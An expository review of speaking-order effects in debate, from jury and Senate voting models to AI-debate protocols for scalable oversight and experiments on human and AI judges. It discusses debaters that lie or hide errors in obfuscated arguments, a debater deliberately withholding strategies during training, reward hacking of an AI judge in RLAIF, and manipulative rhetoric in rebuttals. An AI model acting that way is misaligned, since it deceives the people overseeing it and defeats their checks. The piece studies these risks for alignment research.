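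Decker (2023), in *The Order of Move in a Conversational War of Attrition*, calculated that swapping the jurors' speaking order changes the verdict for some combinations of evidence. If the debate has a fixed last round, it is better to propose last when the jurors' bias outweighs their impatience, and first when impatience outweighs bias. If the debate has no fixed end, going first is always better.

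Decker compares this to a well-known bargaining game in which two people take turns proposing how to divide $100. Suppose there are only two proposals, and both people get nothing if both are rejected. If waiting for the second proposal shrinks the sum to $90, the second proposer can then demand nearly all of it, so the first has to offer about $90 immediately and keeps about $10. If waiting shrinks the sum to $30, the first proposer keeps about $70. If there is no limit on the number of proposals and each rejection shrinks the sum by 10 per cent, neither person can make a final demand, and the first proposer gets about $53.

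In the jurors' debate, the final proposal matters most to jurors who care strongly about the verdict. When both jurors strongly dislike delay, they want to settle early, which helps whoever proposes first. This last-mover advantage therefore depends on everyone knowing when the debate will end.

A deadline also affects the quality of the verdict. Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues report from a companion paper that a deadline always makes jurors worse off if they are unbiased and equally patient. If their interests conflict, a deadline that forces early agreement generally helps. So strict limits make more sense for two hostile governments than for colleagues who are still learning from each other.

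### Debate before each vote

Assemblies often choose among several options by voting on two at a time. *Optimal Institutions for Majoritarian Debate* (Hafer and Landa, 2015) shows that allowing debate to reopen before each vote can bring out arguments before the first vote.

In their example, the US Senate has to choose a tax rate of 18, 25 or 38 per cent on carried interest, a kind of investment income. It first votes between 18 and 38, and then between the winner and 25. Libby wants a high rate and Rich wants a low one. Only one argument remains, about how a higher rate would affect private equity firms that oppose unions. It will lead most senators to prefer 38 per cent if they support unions and 18 per cent if they oppose them, but neither speaker knows which is the case. Without the argument, 38 would beat 18 in the first vote and then lose to 25.

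If the Senate allows debate only before the first vote, both speakers stay silent because each prefers a certain 25 per cent to a gamble between 18 and 38 per cent.

If the Senate can reopen the debate, staying silent no longer guarantees 25 per cent. Once 38 per cent has beaten 18 per cent in the first vote, Libby has nothing to lose by making the argument, because the worst she can get is 25 per cent. Rich expects this, so he makes the argument himself before the first vote, while 18 per cent is still available. The second debate is then unnecessary, but he makes the argument early only because the rules allow one.

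Hafer and Landa prove that with more than two options, only a rule that allows debate before every vote can guarantee an equilibrium in which speakers reveal every argument that could change the result, whatever the options and the order of votes. There may be other equilibria in which they reveal less. If the assembly allows debate before only some votes, the order of the votes can change what speakers reveal. With only two options, one debate is enough to bring out every argument that could change the result.

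However, more opportunity to reply doesn't always produce more information. In another of their examples, two arguments are left and there is one debate before the vote. If the left-wing speaker goes first and the right-wing speaker has the last word, the right-wing speaker makes one argument and stops. If the debate instead continues until nobody wants to add anything, the right-wing speaker knows that the left-wing speaker would respond with the second argument whenever the first had gone badly for the left. He would rather say nothing than risk both arguments coming out, so the voters hear neither.

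## Turn order in the design of AI debate

Juries and parliaments can usually weigh the arguments they hear, but the people who supervise an advanced AI system may be unable to check, on their own, a proof, plan or computer program it produces. AI debate is a proposed way to help them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, usually a human, and training rewards whichever system the judge sides with. Supporters hope that each system will expose the other's errors, so that the judge has to settle only a small point.

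*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. Both debaters state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which the judge picks a winner. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument and leaves out other considerations, such as the beaches and the weather. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, good debaters will steer towards the deciding point.

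### Why the debaters take turns

Irving and colleagues justify the turns by analogy with complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Suppose the judge can do any reasonably fast calculation *H* on a question *q*. If Alice makes a statement *x* and Bob replies with *y*, Alice can win when

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

which means that there is some statement *x* that survives every reply *y*. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all", and so lets the judge settle harder questions. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

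One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 32 primes up to 128, when there are 31. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and she says there are 18 up to 64 and 14 above it. The true figures are 18 and 13, so Bob points to the upper half. Alice then divides her count for that half, and Bob again points to the part that is wrong. After seven divisions only one number is left, such as 91, which Alice says is prime. The judge has to check only that her figures add up and that 91 is 7 × 13.

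If Bob had to choose a half at the moment Alice announced her figures, he could only guess where she had put the error, and he would guess right seven times in a row in one debate out of 128. Simultaneous filing worked well for a receiver whose experts could put everything into one report. Debaters with short turns can't do that, so the judge depends on each side replying to what the other has just said.

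### The second speaker's advantage

Irving and colleagues expected that the order of moves might favour one debater, and their experiment showed that it did. The judge was a simple program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. In games with four pixels in all, where the liar could switch to a different wrong digit during play, the honest debater won 51.0 per cent of games when speaking first and 68.4 per cent when speaking second. When the liar had to name a digit in advance, these figures rose to 83.8 and 86.7 per cent. Early commitment cut the advantage of speaking second from about 17 percentage points to about 3.

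Three remedies have been suggested for the advantage that turn order can give one debater. The debaters could make their statements simultaneously in each round and reply in the next, though this may make good play harder to learn. They could hold two debates with the order reversed, which doubles the judge's work. Or the judge could give the disadvantaged side extra points, as in Go, where the second player gets 6.5 points, but this requires a judge who can score the debate and not just name a winner.

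### Half the gap between the two orders

A debate that is fair to both debaters can still mislead the judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies this with a model called *feature debate*, in which the world consists of many separate facts. The judge asks how likely something is, and each debater answers with a number between 0 and 1. A random draw decides who argues first. The debaters then take turns revealing one fact each, for a fixed number of rounds. Lying doesn't help them, because the judge could check a disputed fact and penalise the liar.

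The judge updates on the revealed facts by Bayes's rule. Unlike the listener in Glazer and Rubinstein's five-point debate, the judge infers nothing from which facts a debater chooses to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins. If that belief is *f* and the answers are *a*₁ and *a*₂, the first debater's payoff is |*f* − *a*₂| − |*f* − *a*₁|, and the second debater's is the negative of that.

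For example, suppose a lamp was off this morning. Three people have since walked past its switch, each with a 10 per cent chance of pressing it. In fact all three pressed it, so the lamp is on. Each debater can reveal one fact, either that a particular person pressed the switch or something irrelevant.

| Facts revealed | Judge's belief that the lamp is on |
|---|---|
| Two irrelevant facts | 0.244 |
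| One press and one irrelevant fact | 0.82 |
| Two presses | 0.10 |

The debater with the higher answer wants the judge's final belief to be high. If this debater speaks second, they can always bring it to 0.82 by answering a press with an irrelevant fact and an irrelevant fact with a press. If they speak first, their best opening is an irrelevant fact. The other debater then adds another, and the belief ends at 0.244. Reversing the order therefore changes the final belief by 0.576.

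Kovařík and Carey prove that every answer between these two beliefs is optimal and that the second debater gains the distance between the two answers. If the answers are 0.3 and 0.7, that debater gains 0.4.

The gap also gives a lower limit on the worst-case error. Both ends of the range are optimal answers, and the truth must be at least half the gap away from one of them. Optimal play can therefore produce an error of at least that size, which is 0.288 in this example. The right answer here is 1, so the error can reach 0.756, and even the best answer in the range is off by 0.18.

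Someone who doesn't know the truth can still test a debate by holding it in both orders. If reversing the order changes the result a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. Drawing lots for the first turn makes the contest fair but doesn't reduce the effect of turn order, and giving the disadvantaged side extra points may hide that effect. Of the remedies that Irving and colleagues suggest, only holding both debates also reveals the problem.

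More turns can remove the gap. With three turns each, either debater could reveal all three presses, whatever the other did. Kovařík and Carey prove that a debate reaches the truth whenever each side has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts. With fewer turns, a dishonest debater can also stall by raising a problem that takes several turns to explain away.

The judge can be wrong even when the gap between the two orders is small. Suppose water flows through a pipe only if three valves are all open, and each valve independently has a 10 per cent chance of being open. All three are open, but each debater has only two turns. The honest debater shows that two valves are open, the other mentions irrelevant facts, and the judge ends up 10 per cent sure that water is flowing. This happens in either order, so the gap is zero, but the judge's error is 0.9.

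The gap also disappears when each fact is independent evidence about the answer, because each side then uses its strongest evidence regardless of the order. The judge can still be wrong if one side has much more unused evidence when the debate ends. With real judges, the first speaker may gain by framing the question, as Kovařík and Carey note, so a large gap may come from the judge's bias.

### Lies that nobody can locate

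In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half contains Alice's error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case, due to Beth Barnes, in which he can't. Alice says that a number is prime when it is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published a fast way to find the factors of such numbers on an ordinary computer. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false, but not which one. Whichever range he picks, Alice divides it again, and he will almost certainly end up at a number that isn't a factor.

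The original proposal for AI debate avoids the *obfuscated arguments problem* only by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. Later protocols deal with the problem by changing what each side must commit to before the other moves.

| Protocol | Alice commits to | Bob then | Who picks the claim to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Answers to parts of the question | Says which answer is false | Bob |
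| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Every step of her argument | Names a faulty step | Bob |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | A list of sub-claims | Gives each a probability | Alice |
| Sensitivity-based debate (2026) | Sub-claims and her answers | Objects to the structure or draws a sub-claim | Chance |

### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater, Alice, writes out her complete argument first. The other, Bob, may then challenge any single step, and the judge checks only that step. A false conclusion needs at least one faulty step, which Bob can find by working through the argument himself. Alice can't hide an error in an enormous range of numbers, because she has to write out the check of every number.

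The guarantee depends on this order. If Bob had to name a step before seeing the argument, Alice could put her mistake in a different step. If she could revise the argument after his challenge, she could fix the step he named and move the mistake to another.

A second version allows for disagreement between human judges. In one example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one study out, saying that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its method. Bob can stop the debate at that point. The judge then asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

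If Bob doesn't object, a random number decides whether the review treats the study as flawed. Each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds them and keeps only the fractional part. For example, 0.3 and 0.9 give 0.2, which is below the 0.75 threshold, so the study counts as flawed. The debaters must choose without seeing each other's numbers, because otherwise whoever chose second could pick the result. Alice and Bob therefore act simultaneously when they produce a random number, but in sequence when one checks the other's work.

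The honest debater needs little more computing power than solving the problem requires, even against an opponent with unlimited power. The number of questions for human judges doesn't grow with the length of the argument, as long as small errors in human judgement can't add up to a different conclusion. In the version with disagreement, the honest debater has at least a 60 per cent chance of winning, and repeating the debate raises that chance.

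The guarantee also requires that people could check the whole argument given enough time, and that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. Writing everything out also takes a lot of work. An AI system that wrote a large computer program would have to write documentation that answered every plausible criticism in advance.

### Letting Bob admit uncertainty

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims instead of having to write out the whole argument. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that sub-claim. A human judges the last sub-claim. If Alice is right about the direction, her reward is larger the further off Bob's estimate is.

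Bob therefore doesn't have to find the lie. In the example with ten ranges, he can give each range a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so nine times out of ten she picks a range where his figure is off by only 0.1. If she repeats the trick in the next round, his figure will probably be off by only 0.01, and she earns very little.

Bob challenges Alice's argument only by doubting it, and Alice challenges his figures. She must list her sub-claims before he gives any figures, and he must give all his figures before she picks one to challenge. If he knew her choice in advance, he could be careful about that figure and careless about the rest.

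The order also matters in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove their result for a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to her whole strategy and Bob then finds his best response. They build Bob's strategy out of Alice's, so hers must be settled first.

The protocol assumes that an honest Alice can answer every sub-claim and that her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims change the conclusion only slightly. Without stability, Bob could defeat a correct argument by casting slight doubt on many of its parts. The protocol then rejects some true claims, but it still doesn't reward false ones on average. An error in the original definition of stability undermined the main theorem, and a corrected version appeared in July 2026. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one.

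### Objecting to a fragile argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with a stronger guarantee. Alice lists her sub-claims and says whether each is true. Bob may object that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, and if it is, she loses. Otherwise he draws one sub-claim at random, using odds that the protocol sets, and the debate continues on it.

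Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 papers on a subject support some claim, and she lists 66 that do. If a majority don't support it, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of finding a mistake, without knowing in advance which papers she is wrong about. If she lists only 50 supporting papers, a single mistake could overturn her conclusion, and his chance of finding it might be only one in 50. In that case he objects to the argument itself instead.

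Li and colleagues measure this with *fractional block sensitivity*, which is about 4 for the first argument and 50 for the second. Bob's chance of drawing a false sub-claim is always at least one divided by the sensitivity. If the sensitivity is at most 4 and the debate goes three levels deep, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim in each debate. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss shows that she lied, and about 190 debates give a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims.

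Alice has to give all her answers before Bob draws a paper to check. If she knew which one he would check, she could tell the truth about that one and lie about the others.

This guarantee holds for every individual question. Each debater does best by following the protocol honestly, whatever the other does, so Alice doesn't have to settle on her strategy before Bob starts learning. Like the 2025 protocol, this one requires that an honest Alice can answer the sub-claims and find a breakdown that isn't too sensitive. The sensitivity requirement excludes many mathematical proofs, in which a single false step ruins the conclusion. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can use far fewer questions than theirs if it can only question human judges and has no information about how they decide.

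### Whether training finds good play

All these results concern debaters who play well, but training may never find a winning strategy even when one exists. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who don't know how the judge decides and learn only from the verdicts. They show that the rivalry meant to expose lies can also prevent learning, by constructing problems that opposed debaters can't learn to solve, although cooperating debaters can after a limited number of mistakes.

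The usual reply is that programs have learned to play Go and chess extremely well through self-play, without any proof that they would. This is encouraging, but a debate judge can pick the wrong winner, which can't happen under the rules of Go. Lechner and colleagues show that in some problems where a learner would make only *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, *k* wrong verdicts can raise the number of mistakes roughly in proportion to *d* × *k*. A better answer may be to choose a protocol that is easier to train. Li and colleagues argue that theirs is, because each debater's best strategy doesn't depend on what the other does.

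A debater might also deliberately avoid good strategies, for example by never trying a counterargument it doesn't want people to learn. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) suggest keeping one debater's strategy fixed while its opponent continues to train. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding anything back. They say nobody yet has a robust way to rule this behaviour out, and limit their argument to settings where a few errors can't do much damage.

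### Whether the judge can recognise a good rebuttal

A correct rebuttal doesn't help if the judge can't tell that it is correct. Irving and colleagues worried that a judge might hold on to a false belief or be unable to follow a long debate about unfamiliar mathematics. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes the same objection, arguing that a judge may be unable to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie when the judge can understand neither.

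Irving and colleagues reply that several judges could vote, judges could improve with training, and debaters can continue until the disputed point is simple. They also propose asking for the judge's opinion after every statement. If that opinion still shifts towards whoever spoke last when the debate is about to end, the debate isn't working.

Recent evidence on whether debate helps judges is mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit on questions whose answers researchers can verify. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though chance could explain that fall.

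The judge has much less to do in the newer protocols, deciding only one small claim at the end, but the protocols depend heavily on that decision being right. Suppose human judges wrongly reject 1 per cent of true final claims, and their errors are independent. An honest Alice would have about an 85 per cent chance of losing at least once over the 190 debates in the example above, so a single loss would no longer show that she had lied. Counting her losses would not help much, because an honest Alice would lose 1 per cent of debates, and a dishonest one might lose fewer than 3 per cent.

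## Measured effects of turn order in AI debate

In the pixel game that Irving and colleagues used to test AI debate, the honest debater won more often when speaking second. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, in which 369 people judged AI-written debates about detective stories with known solutions. They picked the real culprit 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent of the time when it spoke second.

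### Four detective stories

In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each side spoke three times, first describing the scene, then making its accusation, then giving a rebuttal that could reinterpret the evidence but not add to it. The judges read only the debate, not the story.

In 64 of the 68 debates, one side also used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The gap between the two orders was larger among the 72 judges who read debates without tricks, at 75 per cent against 32 per cent.

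These figures are much weaker evidence about speaking order than they look, because Liu and colleagues kept the order fixed within each of their four stories. The culprit's side always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so comparing the two orders also means comparing different stories. The table covers the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed.

| Story | Side that spoke first | Chose the culprit | Chose the first speaker's side |
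|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | Culprit's accuser | 72% | 72% |
| Diamond necklace | Culprit's accuser | 66% | 66% |
| Missing briefcase | Innocent suspect's accuser | 29% | 71% |
| Leprechaun's trophy | Innocent suspect's accuser | 51% | 49% |

The last two stories had the same order, yet accuracy differed between them by 22 points, about as much as it did between the orders. If order made no difference and each story favoured one side by chance, the side that spoke first would still win at least three out of four stories 31 per cent of the time. The published test gives a far smaller probability (*p* < 0.001) because it counts each judge as independent evidence and doesn't account for which story they read.

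Six AI models also judged the debates. In the four debates without tricks, they identified the culprit in 5 of 12 verdicts when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and in 8 of 12 when it spoke second. Twelve verdicts per order are too few to show much, but they don't support a first-speaker advantage. Running every story in both orders would do much to settle whether there is one.

A first-speaker advantage would be plausible in this setting because the judges knew nothing about the case until the first speaker described it. The second speaker also had little chance to exploit having heard the first, since each model followed a plan written in advance and answered a summary of its opponent's planned claim, not the opponent's actual words. Like most of the mock-juror experiments, this one mainly concerns how people read two fixed cases, although most of those experiments found that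 the later side gained.

### When the debaters vote among themselves

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, report a first-speaker advantage from a better-controlled experiment on a different kind of debate, with no assigned sides and no judge. They teamed one strong model with two copies of a weaker one. The three took turns answering a multiple-choice question for four rounds, and the majority of their final answers became the team's answer.

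Ten such teams answered the same 798 questions from four benchmarks, once with the strong model speaking first and once with it speaking last. Xu and colleagues measured influence on the questions where the strong and weak models gave different answers when working alone and the team chose one of those answers. About 45 per cent of questions met both conditions.

| | Strong model first | Strong model last |
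|---|---|---|
| Team settled on the strong model's answer | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Team was correct (all questions) | 68.8% | 66.4% |

A 21-point change in influence changed accuracy by only 2.3 points. The influence figure covers less than half the questions, and on some of those the weak model was right or both were wrong. The strong models averaged 62.3 per cent working alone, so in either order the teams did better on average than their strongest member.

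Only the first speaker answers without having read another answer. A strong model that speaks last has read two, which may well agree because they come from copies of the same model, and it sometimes defers to them. The experiment can't separate the effect of speaking late from that of reading two answers that agree. A third arrangement, with the strong model speaking second, after only one other answer, would help separate them.

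Ottaviani and Sørensen's committees had the opposite problem, because weaker members echoed an expert who spoke first. The usual remedy, letting the least expert member speak first, would have made these AI teams somewhat less accurate.

Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that seems to contradict theirs. Models wrote their views independently, and the researchers varied where each view appeared in the text that the models read before updating their answers. Views placed later had more influence on the outcome. Both results can be true, because a model may give extra weight to whatever it read last, while in a live exchange the first speaker also changes what later speakers write.

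The second effect should matter less in a debate before a judge, because the debaters have to defend their assigned sides and so the first speaker can't persuade the second speaker. Zhang and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to how an AI judge would read a finished transcript.

### Speaking at once or in turn

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) compared simultaneous and sequential debates on subjective questions and found that the sequential format favours the second debater. Because subjective questions have no agreed right answer, the experiment can show who gains from the order but not whether the judge makes more mistakes.

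Two studies that used questions with right answers found no significant difference between the formats. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) tested both formats on 100 grade-school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. It measured how much better a debater scored when arguing for the true answer than for a false one. The table shows the scores converted into the average probability that the judge assigned to the true answer.

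| Format | Two turns | Four turns |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 84.7% | 84.2% |
| Simultaneous | 84.6% | 85.6% |

The figure was 80.9 per cent without any debate. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that the problems may have been too easy for extra turns to help, since in theory they help only with harder problems.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) reported the older result in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a study of nine question sets covering reading, science, logic, mathematics and images. They thought the second debater might gain from having the last word, but found no significant difference between the two formats and concluded that the asymmetry was unimportant.

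That conclusion goes too far if the measure is average accuracy, because an advantage for the second speaker can cancel out in the average. Suppose a judge is right 80 per cent of the time when neither side has an advantage. If speaking second adds ten points to a side's chance of winning, the judge is right 90 per cent of the time when the true side speaks second and 70 per cent when it speaks first. If each order is used equally often, average accuracy is still 80 per cent. These studies are therefore compatible with the second-speaker advantage on subjective questions. Kenton and colleagues found that their AI judges often preferred an answer because of its position, and more so in debate than in other formats.

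*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used simultaneous turns because of earlier evidence that sequential turns can favour the second speaker. The researchers also swapped the order of the arguments, giving 200 debates on 100 pairs of statements. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before a debate to 57.6 per cent after it. The experiment had no sequential version, so it doesn't show whether simultaneous turns contributed to this gain.

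### Reversing the order and shuffling the arguments

An early advantage may wear off in a long debate. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had three AI agents (a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral one) discuss political questions. The agents gave opening statements, argued for ten rounds and then gave closing statements. After each round, another model scored how strongly each agent agreed with a statement on the topic.

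Bandaru and colleagues tried all six speaking orders. Order had a significant effect on average attitudes in the debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence. All three agents began further to the right when the Republican spoke first and further to the left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened, so a judge who stopped the debate after two rounds might have seen an order effect that later disappeared. But the agents were influencing each other, as in Xu and colleagues' teams, and nobody had to pick a winner.

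*Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025) tested the effect of speaking order in debates about whether a news item is real or fake. One side defends the item and the other attacks it, then five AI judges score both sides on criteria such as factual accuracy and source reliability. Across 100 fake and 100 real items, reversing the order changed 12 verdicts. All 12 were close calls, in which a shift of at most five points on a 35-point scale was enough to change the verdict.

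Even 12 may overstate the effect of order. When Han and colleagues kept the order but renamed the sides "Supporter" and "Skeptic", 9 verdicts changed. The debaters' replies are partly random, so a few verdicts would probably change if the same debates were simply run again. Such a repeat would be the right baseline for both tests, but Han and colleagues don't report one. Their system also has one judge write a neutral summary before the others score the debate, which may reduce any preference for the first or last speaker.

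An argument's position can also affect how well an AI judge assesses it, even when the judge doesn't consistently favour early or late arguments. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rank the arguments in human debates by strength. They compared these rankings with the results of a formal method that raises an argument's score for each supporting argument and lowers it for each attacking one. The models saw the text but no record of which argument attacked which.

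The table shows the correlation between the two rankings in debates from an online encyclopedia of pro and con arguments. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none.

| Position in the debate | Plain instructions | Worked examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Second quarter | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Third quarter | −0.04 | 0.67 |
| Last quarter | 0.19 | 0.51 |

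Giving the models three worked examples, each with an analysis of which arguments attack or support others, improved the rankings throughout. They improved most in the third quarter, where the models had done no better than chance. The opening arguments remained the hardest to rank.

Sanayei and colleagues also shuffled the arguments while keeping the same pattern of attack and support. When one model was given worked examples, the correlation between its ranking and the formal method's fell from 0.45 to 0.34 after the shuffle. The formal method gives the same ranking in any order, so the model must have been relying partly on the conversation's natural order. An organiser who rearranges a transcript to remove an order bias could therefore make it harder for an AI judge to follow.

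### Whether another reply helps

Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect from cutting a debate from three rounds to one. They thought later rounds might matter more if training taught debaters to use them to rebut their opponents. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) offers some support for this. In RLAIF, an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward, and a model may learn to please the judge without solving the problem.

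The experiment compared three formats. In the shortest, a model called Alice presents a solution and the judge decides. In the second, an opponent called Bob responds before the decision. In the longest, Alice then rebuts Bob, so she speaks both first and last. When the researchers weakened the judge, its accuracy held up best in the longest format and worst in the shortest, and the trained model's accuracy on separate test problems followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and Alice's rebuttal produced nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

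In her rebuttals, Alice turned to bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob. The extra turn seems to have helped overall, but it also let her practise persuasion unrelated to the solution.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by contrast, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. One model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem and another criticised it, with no training involved. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit of the full debate and used less compute. Debate did better than a single adviser in only three of the five model pairings. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A judge that only summarises the first critique will probably do the same with a rebuttal.

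*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) measures the downside of extra rounds. Its AI judges decide whether attempts to make a model break its safety rules have succeeded. The paper measures their accuracy with κ, a score that corrects for agreement by chance.

| Rounds of debate | κ | Cost of 10,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | $1.24 |
| 1 | 0.696 | $2.87 |
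| 2 | 0.714 | $3.60 |
| 3 | 0.733 | $4.13 |
| 4 | 0.726 | $4.36 |
| 5 | 0.722 | $4.66 |

The first round brings more than three quarters of the total improvement. The second and third add a little, and after that the score falls slightly, possibly by chance. At these prices, three rounds are easy to justify with an AI judge, but a human judge's time costs far more, so the small gain from a third round may not be worth the money.

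The best number of rounds also depends on the material. Han and colleagues got their best results with four rounds for news items of up to 100 words and with five for items of 100 to 300 words, though each group had only 50 items. The third round added a rebuttal stage and the fourth a free debate, so some of the gain may come from the kind of turn rather than the number of turns.

### What the remedies cost

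Kenton and colleagues compared drawing lots for the first turn with holding every debate in both orders, which doubles the number of debates. Using both orders didn't significantly change average accuracy and made it only slightly less variable, so they concluded that a random order is enough. That seems right for training, because a debater's luck evens out over thousands of debates. A random order is less satisfactory for a single important decision, where luck can't even out. In the earlier example, the true side's chance of winning is 90 or 70 per cent depending on the draw.

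The second debate is then worth running because it shows whether the verdict depends on the order, which is the check that Kovařík and Carey's model suggests. In Han and colleagues' test, a reviewer would have had to re-examine only the 12 cases out of 200 in which the verdict reversed. Those cases would be worth re-examining even if randomness caused some of the reversals, because their verdicts changed so easily.

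Judging a debate in both orders to check for order effects is cheaper when the debate is simultaneous. Neither side's statement answers the other's from the same round, so an organiser can show the same statements in the opposite order and pay only for a second judgement. In a sequential debate, the second speaker responds to the first, so the models have to hold a new debate. With human judges, the second version also needs a new judge, because the first already knows both cases. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 for each verdict, plus 50 cents if it was correct, so judging every debate in both orders would have roughly doubled what they spent on judges.

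Simultaneous turns also have a drawback, because they allow one fewer reply than sequential turns. In a sequential debate of three rounds, the first speaker can answer two of the opponent's statements and the second can answer all three. If they write simultaneously, each can answer only two, and both final statements go unanswered. This treats the debaters equally, but the judge may have to assess two new claims that nobody has challenged. The reading order also still has to be decided, since one statement must come first on the page.

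*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) describes a debate format in which a judge's scores influence a partly random speaking order and can silence an agent for a turn. Any bias in the judge then affects who gets to speak as well as how their contributions are scored.

In teams that vote, Xu and colleagues found that instructing the strong model to be less agreeable when it spoke last raised its influence by 9.6 points and the team's accuracy by 1.6 points. This recovered about 70 per cent of the accuracy the team lost by putting the strong model last. Giving the weak models the same instruction lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. The organiser therefore has to know which model is stronger for the remedy to work, and could instead let that model speak first, which did slightly better.

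A ban on new evidence in the closing round was easier to enforce in the detective debates than it is in court, because the evidence was a short story with numbered sentences. The models had to cite the numbers of the sentences they relied on, so a program could check that a rebuttal stayed within the story. The ban would be much harder to enforce in a debate that draws on the open internet. It also doesn't restrict style, and the rhetorical tricks still affected verdicts. Liu and colleagues applied the ban in every debate, so measuring its value would require comparing them with debates in which the last speaker may introduce new evidence.
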